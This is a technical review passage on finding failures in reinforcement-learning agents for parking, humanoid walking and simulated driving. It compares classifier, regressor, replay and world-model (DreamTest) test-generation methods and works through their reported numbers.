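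DonkeyCar is the exception, with 227 changes from fail to pass and 291 from pass to fail. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 23, but the actual difference is 64. Either the finished agent was slightly worse on these tracks than the versions in the log, or the simulator had changed.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several studies in which the same scenario had different outcomes on the same driving simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes, including rounding in floating-point calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, and variation in how long the neural network takes to respond. A steering command that arrives a few milliseconds late on a sharp bend could put a car off the road.

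It is less clear that such effects are large enough. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests gave inconsistent results. If 5% of DonkeyCar tracks were inconsistent, two runs would disagree on at most about 2.5% of all tracks, because even a track with a 50% failure probability gives the same result twice half the time. The observed figure is 10%. This comparison is only a rough guide because the 2022 tests used a different driving system and different failure conditions.

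Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent once on each configuration, and they acknowledge that labels from single runs are noisy. Running it ten times on each would directly measure how much of that noise comes from the simulator.

### Why a ranking can survive wrong labels

A model can learn to rank inputs from recorded failures even if most of them are out of date, because ranking only requires that recorded failures be more likely to fail than recorded passes. In Parking, a recorded failure still fails about 38% of the time and a recorded pass about 0.5% of the time, so the recorded failure is about 85 times as likely to fail. In Humanoid and DonkeyCar, it is about ten times as likely.

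The effect on a predictor depends on where the wrong labels are. Let $\alpha$ be the share of real failures that the log records as passes, and $\beta$ the share of real passes that it records as failures. If these errors are equally common for all kinds of configuration, a model trained on the log learns

$$r(x) = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,f_*(x)$$

As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, $r$ rises whenever $f_*$ rises, so the order is unchanged. In Parking, $\alpha$ is about 31% (20 of 64 failures) and $\beta$ is about 1.6%, so their sum is well below 1. The ranking is therefore correct even though the probabilities are wrong, but the model needs more data to learn the ranking.

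When an agent is very reliable, nearly all the failures recorded from its weaker versions must be out of date. For example, if the weaker versions of the humanoid failed in 1% of episodes and the finished one fails in 0.0009%, the finished one must pass more than 99.9% of the episodes they failed. Uesato and colleagues still found failures much faster than random testing did, so outdated labels alone can't stop the method from working.

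The errors are harmful when they are concentrated in one type of track. If the finished driver has mastered sharp bends, every recorded crash on a sharp bend is out of date, and the model will rank these tracks, which are now safe, as the most likely to cause a crash. More data from the same log would not fix this. The relabelling counts don't show whether the errors in the three logs are concentrated in this way.

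Indirect evidence suggests that errors in the recorded labels do not ruin the ranking. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on configurations and their recorded outcomes, then tested it against both the recorded and the new labels. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when real failures rank near the top and roughly equals the failure rate when the ranking is random. In DonkeyCar, the classifier scored 0.213 on the recorded labels and 0.235 on the new ones, and in Humanoid it scored 0.153 and 0.149. In Parking, the score fell from 0.074 to 0.061, but the failure rate fell proportionally more, from 2.6% to 1.4%, so the classifier beat a random ranking by a larger factor on the new labels. However, the Parking scores varied widely between data splits and are based on few failures.

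They also used ten such classifiers together to rank random configurations and ran the top 50. This is essentially the search of Uesato and colleagues, except that the classifiers don't take the training stage or noise as inputs. It found on average 2.7 new failures in Parking, 14.3 in Humanoid and 6.4 in DonkeyCar, while random testing found fewer than one each in Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four in Humanoid. In Parking, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked layouts yielded no new failure.

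He et al. instead train their risk model only on outcomes of the policy they are currently improving, and collect new outcomes after each update, over six rounds for a walking robot and 17 for robot manipulation. This removes most of the mismatch between the agent that produced the training data and the agent under test. However, it requires new simulator runs in every round and a policy that still fails often enough to provide examples, and the 2018 humanoid failed too rarely for that.

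## Failure classifiers and regressors as search guides

Ranking random configurations, as Uesato and colleagues did, can find only failures that happen to be in the random pool. Biagiola and Tonella also learn a failure predictor from the training log, but they use its output as the fitness for a search that alters configurations step by step. Their tool, Indago, works as follows:

1. It drops the earliest episodes from the log.
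2. It trains a small neural network to predict failure from the configuration alone.
3. A hill climber or genetic algorithm looks for the configuration with the highest predicted failure probability. It has 5 seconds per test in Parking and Humanoid, and 30 in DonkeyCar.
4. The agent runs on that configuration in the simulator, which settles whether it fails.

Indago trains the network once and then repeats the search for every test it proposes.

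### Training the classifier

Dropping the earliest episodes from the log removes failures that have little to do with the finished agent, but it also leaves the network with fewer failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs between 5% and 80% of the log. The best classifiers came from dropping the first 50% in Parking, 10% in Humanoid and 30% in DonkeyCar.

Even then, a network could get a low average loss by calling nearly everything a pass. Indago therefore gives each episode a weight that depends on its outcome,

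$$w_c = \frac{N}{2N_c}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $N_c$ is the number with outcome $c$. If 100 of 5,000 episodes failed, each failure has a weight of 25 and each pass about 0.51, so the two groups contribute equally to the loss.

In this example, the weights would make a perfectly trained network give a score of 0.5 to a configuration that fails 2% of the time, the average failure rate in the log. A score above 0.5 therefore means only that the configuration is more likely than average to fail.

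Each network has one to four hidden layers of 32 units. Biagiola and Tonella evaluated the networks on held-out episodes by precision, the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall, the share of real failures that they predicted. They chose the network with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%, because false alarms would misdirect the search.

| | Precision | Recall |
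|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| DonkeyCar | 25% | 12% |

### Choosing what to change

Instead of changing a parameter at random, Indago can use saliency, which measures how strongly each input affects the network's output. It computes the derivative of the predicted failure probability $f$ with respect to every parameter and picks the parameter with the largest derivative, ignoring the sign:

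$$j = \arg\max_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If the derivative is positive, the search increases that parameter, and otherwise it decreases it.

Suppose a Parking layout has goal slot 20, a heading of 0.0, the agent's car at the centre, and other cars in slots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19. If the derivative of the predicted failure probability is 0.6 for the heading and close to zero for everything else, the search increases the heading. An increase of 0.3 would raise the predicted probability by 0.18 if the slope stayed the same.

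The derivative gives only the direction of the change, so Indago chooses its size at random. Hill climbing makes several copies of a layout, changes the same parameter by a different amount in each, and keeps the copy with the highest score.

Derivatives have two weaknesses here. First, they depend on the inputs' units. One unit of heading is a full turn, while one unit of goal slot is a single slot. Unless the inputs are rescaled, a slope of 0.6 per turn ranks above a slope of 0.05 per slot, although moving the goal across all 20 slots could change the score more. Second, derivatives describe only the effect of small changes, and Indago's changes can be large. A heading of 0.99 points almost the same way as 0.0, but the network receives two very different numbers.

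Hill climbing starts from one recorded failure at a time. The genetic algorithm can fill its initial population with recorded failures, and it later replaces the worst members with more recorded failures so that the population doesn't stagnate.

### What 100 tests found

Biagiola and Tonella trained an agent for each task until it had succeeded in its last 100 episodes. Every method then proposed 100 configurations, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times, for a total of 210,000 simulator runs. Their main baseline, which they call sampling, is the ranking method of Uesato and colleagues, given the same time per test. They also replayed failures from the training log. The table gives the average number of failures, with saliency and failure seeds enabled for both searches.

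| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of recorded failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

According to the abstract, Indago finds 50% more failures than the previous best method. This figure compares the average number of failures found by hill climbing (about 9) and by sampling (about 6) across the three tasks, though the rounded counts in the table give 42%. Hill climbing found no more failures than sampling in Parking, three times as many in Humanoid (three instead of one), and just over twice as many in DonkeyCar.

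Biagiola and Tonella attribute the differences to the test spaces. Parking has few constraints and mostly discrete parameters, so a computer can generate many random layouts in five seconds, and some will score highly. Humanoid has 47 continuous parameters, which random generation covers poorly. In DonkeyCar, most random tracks are invalid, for example because they cross themselves, and altering a valid track takes less time than finding a new one.

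The rules also help the search in DonkeyCar because they require at least one sharp bend. When Biagiola and Tonella removed the curve requirements, hill climbing with random starts and random changes found one failure instead of three, and the equivalent genetic algorithm found three instead of six.

The Humanoid counts are low partly because a pose qualifies as a failure only if it causes a fall in more than half of ten runs. Xu and colleagues ran each pose once, so poses that only sometimes cause a fall could count too. When they used a single classifier to rank random poses, they found 11.6 new failures in 50 tests, whereas sampling found one in 100. They also used a different agent and training log, so the definition of failure may not explain the whole gap.

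The failing configurations that Indago found were solvable. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on them, and all three agents learned to pass them.

### Where the gain comes from

The four versions of each search show how much saliency and failure seeds contribute. Each cell gives the failures in Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar.

| Search | Random changes | Saliency-guided changes |
|---|---|---|
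| Hill climbing, random start | 4 / 1 / 3 | 6 / 4 / 2 |
| Hill climbing, failure seed | 5 / 2 / 4 | 13 / 3 / 11 |
| Genetic algorithm, random start | 6 / 2 / 6 | 8 / 1 / 5 |
| Genetic algorithm, failure seeds | 11 / 2 / 22 | 27 / 4 / 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella conclude that saliency makes the search more effective in all three tasks. It raised the average in all six comparisons with failure seeds, but with random starts it raised three averages and lowered three. The network may give more reliable directions near recorded failures than in parts of the test space where its training data contains only passes.

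Without failure seeds, Indago did not clearly beat sampling. In Parking, all four versions with random starts found fewer failures than sampling, although they used the same classifier and the same amount of time. One possible reason is that maximizing the classifier's score also leads the search to configurations where the classifier is wrong. Hill climbing can also get stuck at a low local maximum.

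Much of Indago's advantage over sampling therefore seems to come from starting at known failures. Some of the failures it reports may also be recorded ones that the search hardly changed. Later studies address this problem by counting only new failures.

### Many failures of one kind

A tester usually wants different kinds of failure, since 40 crashes on the same bend may all have one cause. Biagiola and Tonella describe two kinds in Parking, where the car either runs out of time before reaching the slot with the right heading or hits the car next to the slot. In Humanoid, one robot falls within about 70 steps, while another stumbles at around step 120, recovers, and falls at around step 200.

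To measure this variety, they group failing episodes with similar trajectories into clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters and $p_i$ is the share of the method's failures in cluster $i$. With two clusters and ten failures, an even split gives an entropy of 100%, a nine-to-one split gives 47%, and putting all ten in one cluster gives 0%.

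| Method | Parking, coverage / entropy | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 41% / 23% | 25% / 0% | 75% / 38% |
| Hill climbing | 66% / 59% | 80% / 54% | 100% / 87% |
| Genetic algorithm | 52% / 29% | 75% / 44% | 70% / 13% |

The genetic algorithm found 42 failures in DonkeyCar, but the agent failed in nearly the same way in most of them. Hill climbing found only 11, but they were spread fairly evenly over every cluster. In Parking, hill climbing found as many failures as sampling did, and its failures were more varied, although the difference in coverage was not statistically significant. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing because the failures it finds are more varied.

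They apply the same measures to the configurations, and the results can differ. The genetic algorithm's failing tracks in DonkeyCar had an entropy of 98%, so very different tracks led to very similar crashes.

Hill climbing starts each search from a separate recorded failure and stays near it, so varied seeds lead to varied results. The genetic algorithm mixes its seeds and favours the highest-scoring candidates, which can draw the whole population towards one region.

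### How a weak classifier can guide a search

Despite its low precision and recall, the Parking classifier raised the number of failures from 1 in 100 random tests to 13 with sampling.

The benefit depends on how much more often the classifier flags failures than passes. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van den Wildenberg (2025) split the same log with the same 5% cut-off for test data, and 4.8% of the test episodes were failures. At that rate, a precision of 24% and a recall of 17% mean that the classifier flags 17% of failures and about 2.7% of passes. The finished agent fails on about 1% of random layouts. If the classifier flagged the same shares of failures and passes among 10,000 random layouts, it would flag 17 of the 100 failures and about 270 of the 9,900 passes. About 6% of the flagged layouts would fail, six times the rate for random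 layouts.

Indago does better than that because it runs only the flagged layouts with the highest scores, and a larger share of those fail. Precision at a cut-off of 0.5 is a poor guide to the failure rate at the top of the ranking.

Low recall limits the variety of failures found more than their number. A tester who can run only 100 tests doesn't need a model that recognises every failing layout. But if the 83% of failing layouts that the model misses include a whole kind of failure, such as collisions after a tight turn, the model won't guide the search towards them.

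The reported precision is uncertain. Biagiola and Tonella's test set was half the size of van den Wildenberg's, so it probably contained about 40 failures. At 17% recall, the classifier caught about seven of them. Biagiola and Tonella also chose this network from 36 combinations of settings, each trained ten times, apparently by its results on the same test set, so it may have scored best partly by luck.

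Other students at Delft used their own splits of the log to test a classifier that Biagiola and Tonella had supplied. In *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ramai (2025) measured a precision of 9.9% and a recall of 42%. Montero González (2025), whose thesis is also called *Surrogate Reloaded*, measured 11.0% and 48%. This classifier may not be the one in the original paper, since Montero González describes a network with two hidden layers and the paper reports four for Parking. The genetic algorithm guided by this classifier found 15 failures in 50 tests.

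High precision on the log also doesn't guarantee a successful search. The Humanoid classifier had the best precision of the three, 62%, but sampling with it found no more failures than random testing. The agent's performance had dropped partway through training, and the held-out episodes included some from that period. The classifier may have been good at predicting the failures of an earlier version of the agent than the one being tested.

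### When replay does better

In Parking, replaying recorded failures produced 31 failures, more than any version of Indago and more than twice as many as hill climbing.

It worked because many of the recorded failures still made the finished agent fail. Assuming Biagiola and Tonella replayed 100 of them per repetition, as with the other methods, the agent failed again on 31%, close to the 38% in the Parking log that Xu and colleagues later reran. A layout on which the agent has crashed is better evidence than a high score from a classifier that is often wrong, and altering the layout can make it easier for the agent.

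Replay did poorly in Humanoid, where only one recorded failure in 100 recurred. Performance had dropped during training, so the log contained many failures that the final agent no longer had. In DonkeyCar, replay found slightly more failures than hill climbing, and the genetic algorithm found about three times as many. But when Biagiola and Tonella clustered the trajectories from replay and the genetic algorithm together, the replayed failures had an entropy of 76% and the genetic algorithm's only 7%.

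Replay is limited by the size of the log, however. The Parking log contained 206 failures after the first 30% of episodes, and if 31% still failed, replaying them all would yield only about 64 failures.

Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both methods, on the grounds that they find different failures. Their evidence is a purity score for each cluster,

$$G = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of the cluster's failures that came from replay. An even mix gives 50%, and a cluster with failures from only one method gives 100%. The average was 81% for the genetic algorithm and 68% for hill climbing.

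These averages overstate the difference, because purity also rises when one method finds more failures than the other. In Parking, replay found 31 failures and hill climbing found 13. If both had spread their failures over the clusters in the same proportions, purity would have been 58%. It was 60% for configurations and 67% for trajectories, so these two methods found largely similar failures. The genetic algorithm found 27 failures, which would give a purity of 50% under the same assumption, but the measured purity was 82%. The case for combining replay with a search is therefore much stronger for the genetic algorithm than for hill climbing.

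### Classifier or regressor

Unlike a classifier, a regressor is trained on how close each episode came to failure, so it can also learn from a car that nearly left the road. Biagiola and Tonella tried one in a second experiment, designed so that replaying logged failures would not work. They trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks, with no parked cars in Parking, smaller differences in starting pose in Humanoid, and gentler curves in DonkeyCar. After they dropped the early episodes, the logs for Parking and DonkeyCar contained only 17 and 13 failures. The Humanoid log still had 318, but replaying them found only one failure.

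The regressor predicts a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is a failure, and the search minimizes this number. The number is based on the height margin in Humanoid, the car's largest distance from the centre of the track in DonkeyCar, and episode length in Parking, where longer episodes are closer to 0.

Most episodes in these logs are far from failure, so a regressor could get a low average error by predicting a large margin every time. Biagiola and Tonella therefore give rare values a higher weight in training, much as they weight failures for the classifier.

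They used each model to guide the same search, hill climbing with saliency and random starts. Xu and colleagues compared the two types of model again in 2026, on logs with many more failures. They used outcomes from the finished agent to measure how well each model ranked failures above passes.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures, Biagiola and Tonella | 17 | 318 | 13 |
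| Failures found in 100 tests, classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Failures found in 100 tests, regressor | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Recorded failures, Xu and colleagues | 132 | 836 | 663 |
| AUPRC, classifier | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| AUPRC, regressor | 0.030 | 0.132 | 0.204 |

The regressor found about four times as many failures as the classifier in Humanoid and three times as many in DonkeyCar. In the later study, the regressor ranked failures less well than the classifier in all three tasks. The studies differ in several ways, so the two results are compatible.

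The most obvious difference is the number of recorded failures. With 13 crashes in 1,445 episodes, a classifier has only 13 examples of failure to learn from, while a regressor can also learn from every episode in which the car drifted wide and recovered. Near misses add less when there are 663 crashes. This explanation fits DonkeyCar well but Humanoid less well, since the Humanoid log had 318 failures. However, most of those failures came from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and the heights in passing episodes may have been a better guide to the finished agent's weak points.

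The studies also measured different abilities. AUPRC depends only on whether failures rank above passes. If two cars stay on the road, one 20 centimetres from the edge and the other a metre away, AUPRC is the same whichever the model ranks as riskier. Hill climbing from a random track depends on that order, because the search has to move from safe tracks to dangerous ones. Xu and colleagues did not test their regressor with hill climbing, the search in which Biagiola and Tonella's regressor had done best.

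The regressor had mixed results in other searches. When a single model guided the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar, the search found 5.1 new failures in 50 tests, averaged over seven runs, with the regressor and 0.4 with the classifier. In Parking, it found 3.8 with the regressor and 5.4 with the classifier. The regressor also ranked failures slightly better than the classifier on two of five sets of unusual configurations: Parking layouts with goal slots missing from the training data, and the Humanoid poses with the most extreme torso heights.

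Parking was the regressor's worst task in both studies. Biagiola and Tonella blame the use of episode length, which depends partly on how far away the car starts. Episode length also doesn't measure how close the car came to a collision. A car that parks in 20 steps after missing its neighbour by a centimetre gets the same value as one that parks in 20 steps in an empty row. If the first car had touched its neighbour, its value would have been 0, so the measure jumps where a margin should change gradually.

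A regressor trained on the smallest gap to another car might do better, but neither study reports one. Designing such a measure takes knowledge of the task, which a classifier doesn't need. The results favour the regressor when a tester has few recorded failures and a measure that tracks the real danger. A classifier is the safer choice when there are hundreds of recorded failures or no good measure.

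### Other kinds of model

Indago uses a standard neural network, but the search doesn't require one. Xu and colleagues also tested the three statistical models from SAMOTA. One of them, the polynomial model, takes products of parameters as additional inputs, which can represent combinations such as a certain heading with a certain goal slot.

The polynomial model ranked failures better than the neural classifier in Humanoid, with an AUPRC of 0.177 against 0.149, and in DonkeyCar, with 0.304 against 0.235. In Parking, the classifier ranked them better, with 0.061 against 0.049. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella compared five model types on the same tasks in a 2026 preprint, also called *Surrogate Reloaded*. According to Xu and colleagues, Bartlett's team also found that the best type depends on the task.

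Models that rank logged layouts about equally well can lead a search to very different numbers of failures. When groups of ten models guided the genetic algorithm in Parking, the classifiers found 11.2 new failures in 50 tests, the polynomial models 1.5, and the radial basis functions none. Yet on the logged layouts, single radial basis function models had separated failures from passes about as well as the classifier. A genetic algorithm creates layouts unlike those in the log and keeps the ones that score highest, so its results depend on how accurate the model is outside its training data.

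In 2025, three bachelor's students at Delft, supervised by Panichella and Bartlett, tried other replacements in their theses. All three used only the Parking task and the same log. Each ran the genetic algorithm 50 times with 50 tests per run, starting from recorded failures, and compared the results with those of the same baseline classifier.

| Model | Failures in 50 tests | Precision | Recall |
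|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 15.0 | 10–11% | 42–48% |
| Boosted trees (Ramai) | 17.7 | 44% | 53% |
| Bayesian neural network (Montero González) | 19.1 | 19% | 31% |
| LSTM (van den Wildenberg) | 17.3 | 12% | 29% |

Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They had by far the best precision but led to only 2.7 more failures than the baseline. Their output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't be used directly for saliency. Ramai acknowledges that the comparison may favour the trees, because they were tuned much more than the baseline.

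A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number, which is meant to keep it from overfitting to a few examples. Montero González found that such a network separated failures from passes no better than the baseline overall, but found 28% more failures in the search. He had chosen it from ten versions because it found the most failures in a preliminary trial. In that trial, the versions found between 8.3 and 18.2 failures each, with an average of 12, and eight of them did worse than the baseline's 15. The final 50 runs confirm that the chosen network was good, but not that Bayesian networks are generally better. The spread among the ten versions was larger than any difference between the types in the table.

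In the third thesis, van den Wildenberg used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. The aim was to use the car's recorded movements, which Indago ignores. At each step, the network received the layout and the car's current position and heading. During a search there is no recording yet, so the network had only the starting layout.

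He chose the LSTM for the search because it was the only one of his five best candidates to find significantly more failures than the baseline. He concludes that precision may matter less than Biagiola and Tonella argue, because the LSTM's precision was 11.5%, less than half of the 24% they reported. But the other two students measured the baseline classifier's precision at only about 10%, so the LSTM may not have been less precise than the baseline.

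Sequence length had a clearer effect. He trained networks on sequences of 2, 8 and 32 steps. Of the 15 best networks, 11 used two steps and none used 32. He suggests that the longer recordings contained obvious signs of trouble, such as a car about to hit its neighbour, and that the networks learned to rely on them. Those signs were missing when the networks had to evaluate a layout before the car had moved. To use such signs in a search, a model would have to predict the car's movements.

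## Scoring a test by predicting the whole episode

Xu and colleagues built DreamTest, which takes an untried configuration, generates a whole episode, including the car's movements, without running the simulator or the agent, and estimates how likely that episode is to end in failure. Like Indago, it learns from the training log, but it also uses the observation, action and reward recorded at every step. All the results on DreamTest come from a single October 2026 preprint by its developers.

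### World models

A world model is a learned model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Running it repeatedly, each time from its last prediction, produces an imagined episode. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one on 10,000 episodes of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. At each step, the model predicted a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die in it. These predictions were enough to train an agent to play without running the game during its training.

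The agent also learned to exploit the model's mistakes. In some imagined episodes it moved in a way that made fireballs vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed nearly all randomness from the model's predictions, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps out of 2,100 in the imagined game and 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play. With more randomness, it averaged 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one.

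Just as a search over configurations can exploit Indago's classifier, it can exploit a world model by finding configurations that lead to a crash only in the model.

DreamTest adapts a design from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), in which the model splits the state into two parts. The first, $h_t$, is determined by the previous step and serves as a memory. The model draws the second, $z_t$, at random, so the same start can lead to different futures. Hafner and colleagues argue that a model with only the random part has trouble remembering anything for many steps, and that a model with only the memory can represent just one future and is easy to exploit.

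### From a configuration to an imagined episode

DreamTest generates an episode as follows:

1. A network converts the configuration $c$ into the initial memory $h_0$, and the model draws $z_0$ from a distribution that depends on $h_0$.
2. The action model predicts the agent's next action, $\hat{a}_t$, from the current state.
3. The transition updates both parts of the state, where $e_c$ is a numerical summary of the configuration:

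$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, [z_{t-1}, \hat{a}_t, e_c]), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

4. Two more outputs estimate the probability $\hat{d}_t$ that the episode ends at this step and the probability $\hat{y}_t$ that it is a failure if it ends here.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or has reached a fixed maximum length. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard network for updating a memory.

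The original design infers its starting state from observations. An untried configuration has no observations, so Xu and colleagues added the first step. They also give the model the configuration at every transition, so if a DonkeyCar track has a sharp bend near the end, the model still has the shape of that bend when the imagined car reaches it.

The model is trained on recorded episodes to predict the next observation, reward and action, and its predictions are compared with the recorded values. It learns the agent's behaviour by imitation. The failure output gets a label only at the last step of each episode, because a car that crashes at step 60 may have been driving well at step 5.

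During training, the model receives the real observation at every step, but during a search it has only its own predictions, so small errors can build up. Xu and colleagues therefore also train it to predict the random part of the state without the current observation. For Humanoid and DonkeyCar, they extend this to predictions several steps ahead, a technique from Hafner and colleagues called latent overshooting. They turned it off for Parking as a result of tuning.

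The log contains actions from many versions of the agent, and the action model imitates all of them, so it may predict mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work query the real policy instead.

### Turning imagined episodes into a score

The model is usually unsure when an episode ends, so DreamTest weights the failure prediction at each step by the probability that the episode ends there. The episode has to survive all earlier steps first, which gives a weight of

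$$w_t = \hat{d}_t \prod_{i<t} (1-\hat{d}_i)$$

The score of a configuration is the weighted sum, averaged over $K$ imagined episodes:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t w_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

If some probability remains when the imagined episode stops, DreamTest adds it to the last step, so that the weights sum to 1.

Suppose an imagined Parking episode has three steps. The car sets off, squeezes past a parked car, and reaches its slot.

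| Step | Probability of ending, if still running | Weight | Predicted failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.378 + 0.162 left over = 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.108 |

The episode scores 0.442, mostly because of the likely collision at step 2. In a second imagined episode from the same layout, the car passes at a safer distance, and the probability of ending at step 2 is 0.05. If everything else is the same, the weights are 0.10, 0.045 and 0.855, and the score is about 0.22. The layout's score is the average of the two episodes' scores, 0.33.

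The imagined episodes differ because each has its own random draws of $z_t$ and a different random set of the network's units switched off for the whole episode. Since Parking is deterministic, the spread between its imagined episodes comes from the model's uncertainty.

### How well the scores rank failures

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five models that use only the configuration: Indago's classifier and regressor, and SAMOTA's Kriging, polynomial and radial basis function models. The table shows the AUPRC of DreamTest and of the best of the five, on the logged outcomes and on the outcomes from re-running the finished agent.

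| | Logged outcomes, DreamTest | Logged outcomes, best other | New outcomes, DreamTest | New outcomes, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.156 | 0.074 (classifier) | 0.120 | 0.061 (classifier) |
| Humanoid | 0.210 | 0.178 (polynomial) | 0.198 | 0.177 (polynomial) |
| DonkeyCar | 0.393 | 0.263 (polynomial) | 0.422 | 0.304 (polynomial) |

The gains of 97%, 12% and 39% in the paper's abstract are based on the new outcomes. The gains are larger on the logged outcomes, at about 111%, 18% and 49%.

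DreamTest's lead in AUPRC was statistically significant against every model in Parking and DonkeyCar. In Humanoid, its lead over the polynomial model was not significant on either set of outcomes, and its lead over the radial basis functions was not significant on the new outcomes. DreamTest did significantly better than the polynomial model in Humanoid on a second measure, which is how often a model scores a random failure from the log above a random pass (81% against 76%). AUPRC depends more than this measure does on the top of the ranking, where a tester with 50 runs will look.

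Even with the best scoring method, many of the layouts ranked near the top are ones the policy passes. An AUPRC of 0.156 means roughly that if a tester goes down the list and calculates the share of failures so far at each real failure, those shares average 16%. The Parking figures are also noisy. Each test split contains about 26 logged failures, or about 13 on the new outcomes, and DreamTest's score of 0.120 has a standard deviation of 0.063 across splits. All ten splits come from the same log, so they are not independent, and the significance tests probably overstate the evidence.

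The comparison also gives DreamTest more data than the other models, which can't use the step-by-step records. Using those records is the point of the method, but as a result the table doesn't show whether the gain comes from imagining episodes or just from the extra data.

### Unusual configurations

A search often produces configurations unlike those in the log, so Xu and colleagues also built five test sets of unusual configurations and labelled them by running the finished agents on them.

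| Test set | DreamTest | Best other |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, goal slots missing from the training data | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| Humanoid, 20% most extreme torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 |
| Humanoid, 5% most extreme torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 |
| DonkeyCar, 20% of tracks with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 |

DreamTest had the highest AUPRC on all five sets, and 23 of the 25 comparisons were significant. The two exceptions were its leads over the second-best model on the missing goal slots and on the most extreme 5% of torso heights. The ten repetitions in each comparison used the same training data and test set and differed only in the random seed for training. A significant result therefore shows that DreamTest reliably wins on that set of configurations, but a fresh set could give a different result.

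Four of these scores are higher than the ones on ordinary configurations, but AUPRC rises with the failure rate, and sharp curves and odd poses probably cause more failures. The chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random pass doesn't depend on the failure rate. For DonkeyCar, this chance drops from 83% on ordinary tracks to 75% on the curviest. In Parking, it stays at about 81% for new starting positions but drops from 82% to 63% for new goal slots, where the radial basis functions reach 64%. The model seems to work well for starting positions slightly outside the training area, but much less well for a goal slot that the agent never had to reach in the training data.

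### Does imagining the episode help?

To separate the effect of imagining episodes from that of the extra data, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but fitted a linear classifier to its internal summary of the configuration instead of generating episodes. They also tried shorter imagined episodes and other ways to compute the score. The table gives the AUPRC on the logged outcomes.

| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
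|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Score after 0 steps | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Score after 1 step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| Quarter of the full length | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Half of the full length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Average failure prediction over all steps | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Highest failure prediction at any step | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
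| Failure prediction at the last step | 0.062 | 0.178 | 0.150 |
| One imagined episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |

Every version did significantly worse than the full one, except for the version without imagination in Humanoid.

In Parking, DreamTest keeps more than half of its lead over Indago's classifier without imagination (0.121 against 0.074), so most of the lead seems to come from training on the step-by-step records. Imagination adds the rest, and that difference is only just significant (p = 0.049).

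In DonkeyCar, removing imagination cuts DreamTest's score by more than half, to 0.177. That is lower than the 0.213 of Indago's classifier, which never had the step-by-step records, so the linear classifier may be too weak for this task. A more flexible one might do better with the same summary. DreamTest's lead over the polynomial model, 0.393 against 0.263, is therefore a more cautious estimate of its gain in DonkeyCar.

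Imagination adds almost nothing in Humanoid. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the configuration is the robot's initial physical state, which largely determines whether it will keep its balance. A robot that starts with its torso tilted and moving forwards is already falling, and a model can learn this directly from the 47 numbers. In the driving task, the car's speed at the fourth bend depends on how the agent drives the first three, so a model can't read it directly from the track description.

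The results for shorter imagined episodes appear to conflict with this explanation, since halving the length in Humanoid lowers the score from 0.210 to 0.115. This is probably because the failure output gets labels only at the ends of episodes, and 93% of Humanoid episodes run to the time limit. If the imagined episode stops halfway, all the remaining weight falls on a state in which the robot is normally still walking, and the failure output has not been trained on such states. For the same reason, all three scores are close to those of a random ranking at zero steps. The shorter episodes therefore exaggerate how much imagination matters, and the version without imagination is a fairer test.

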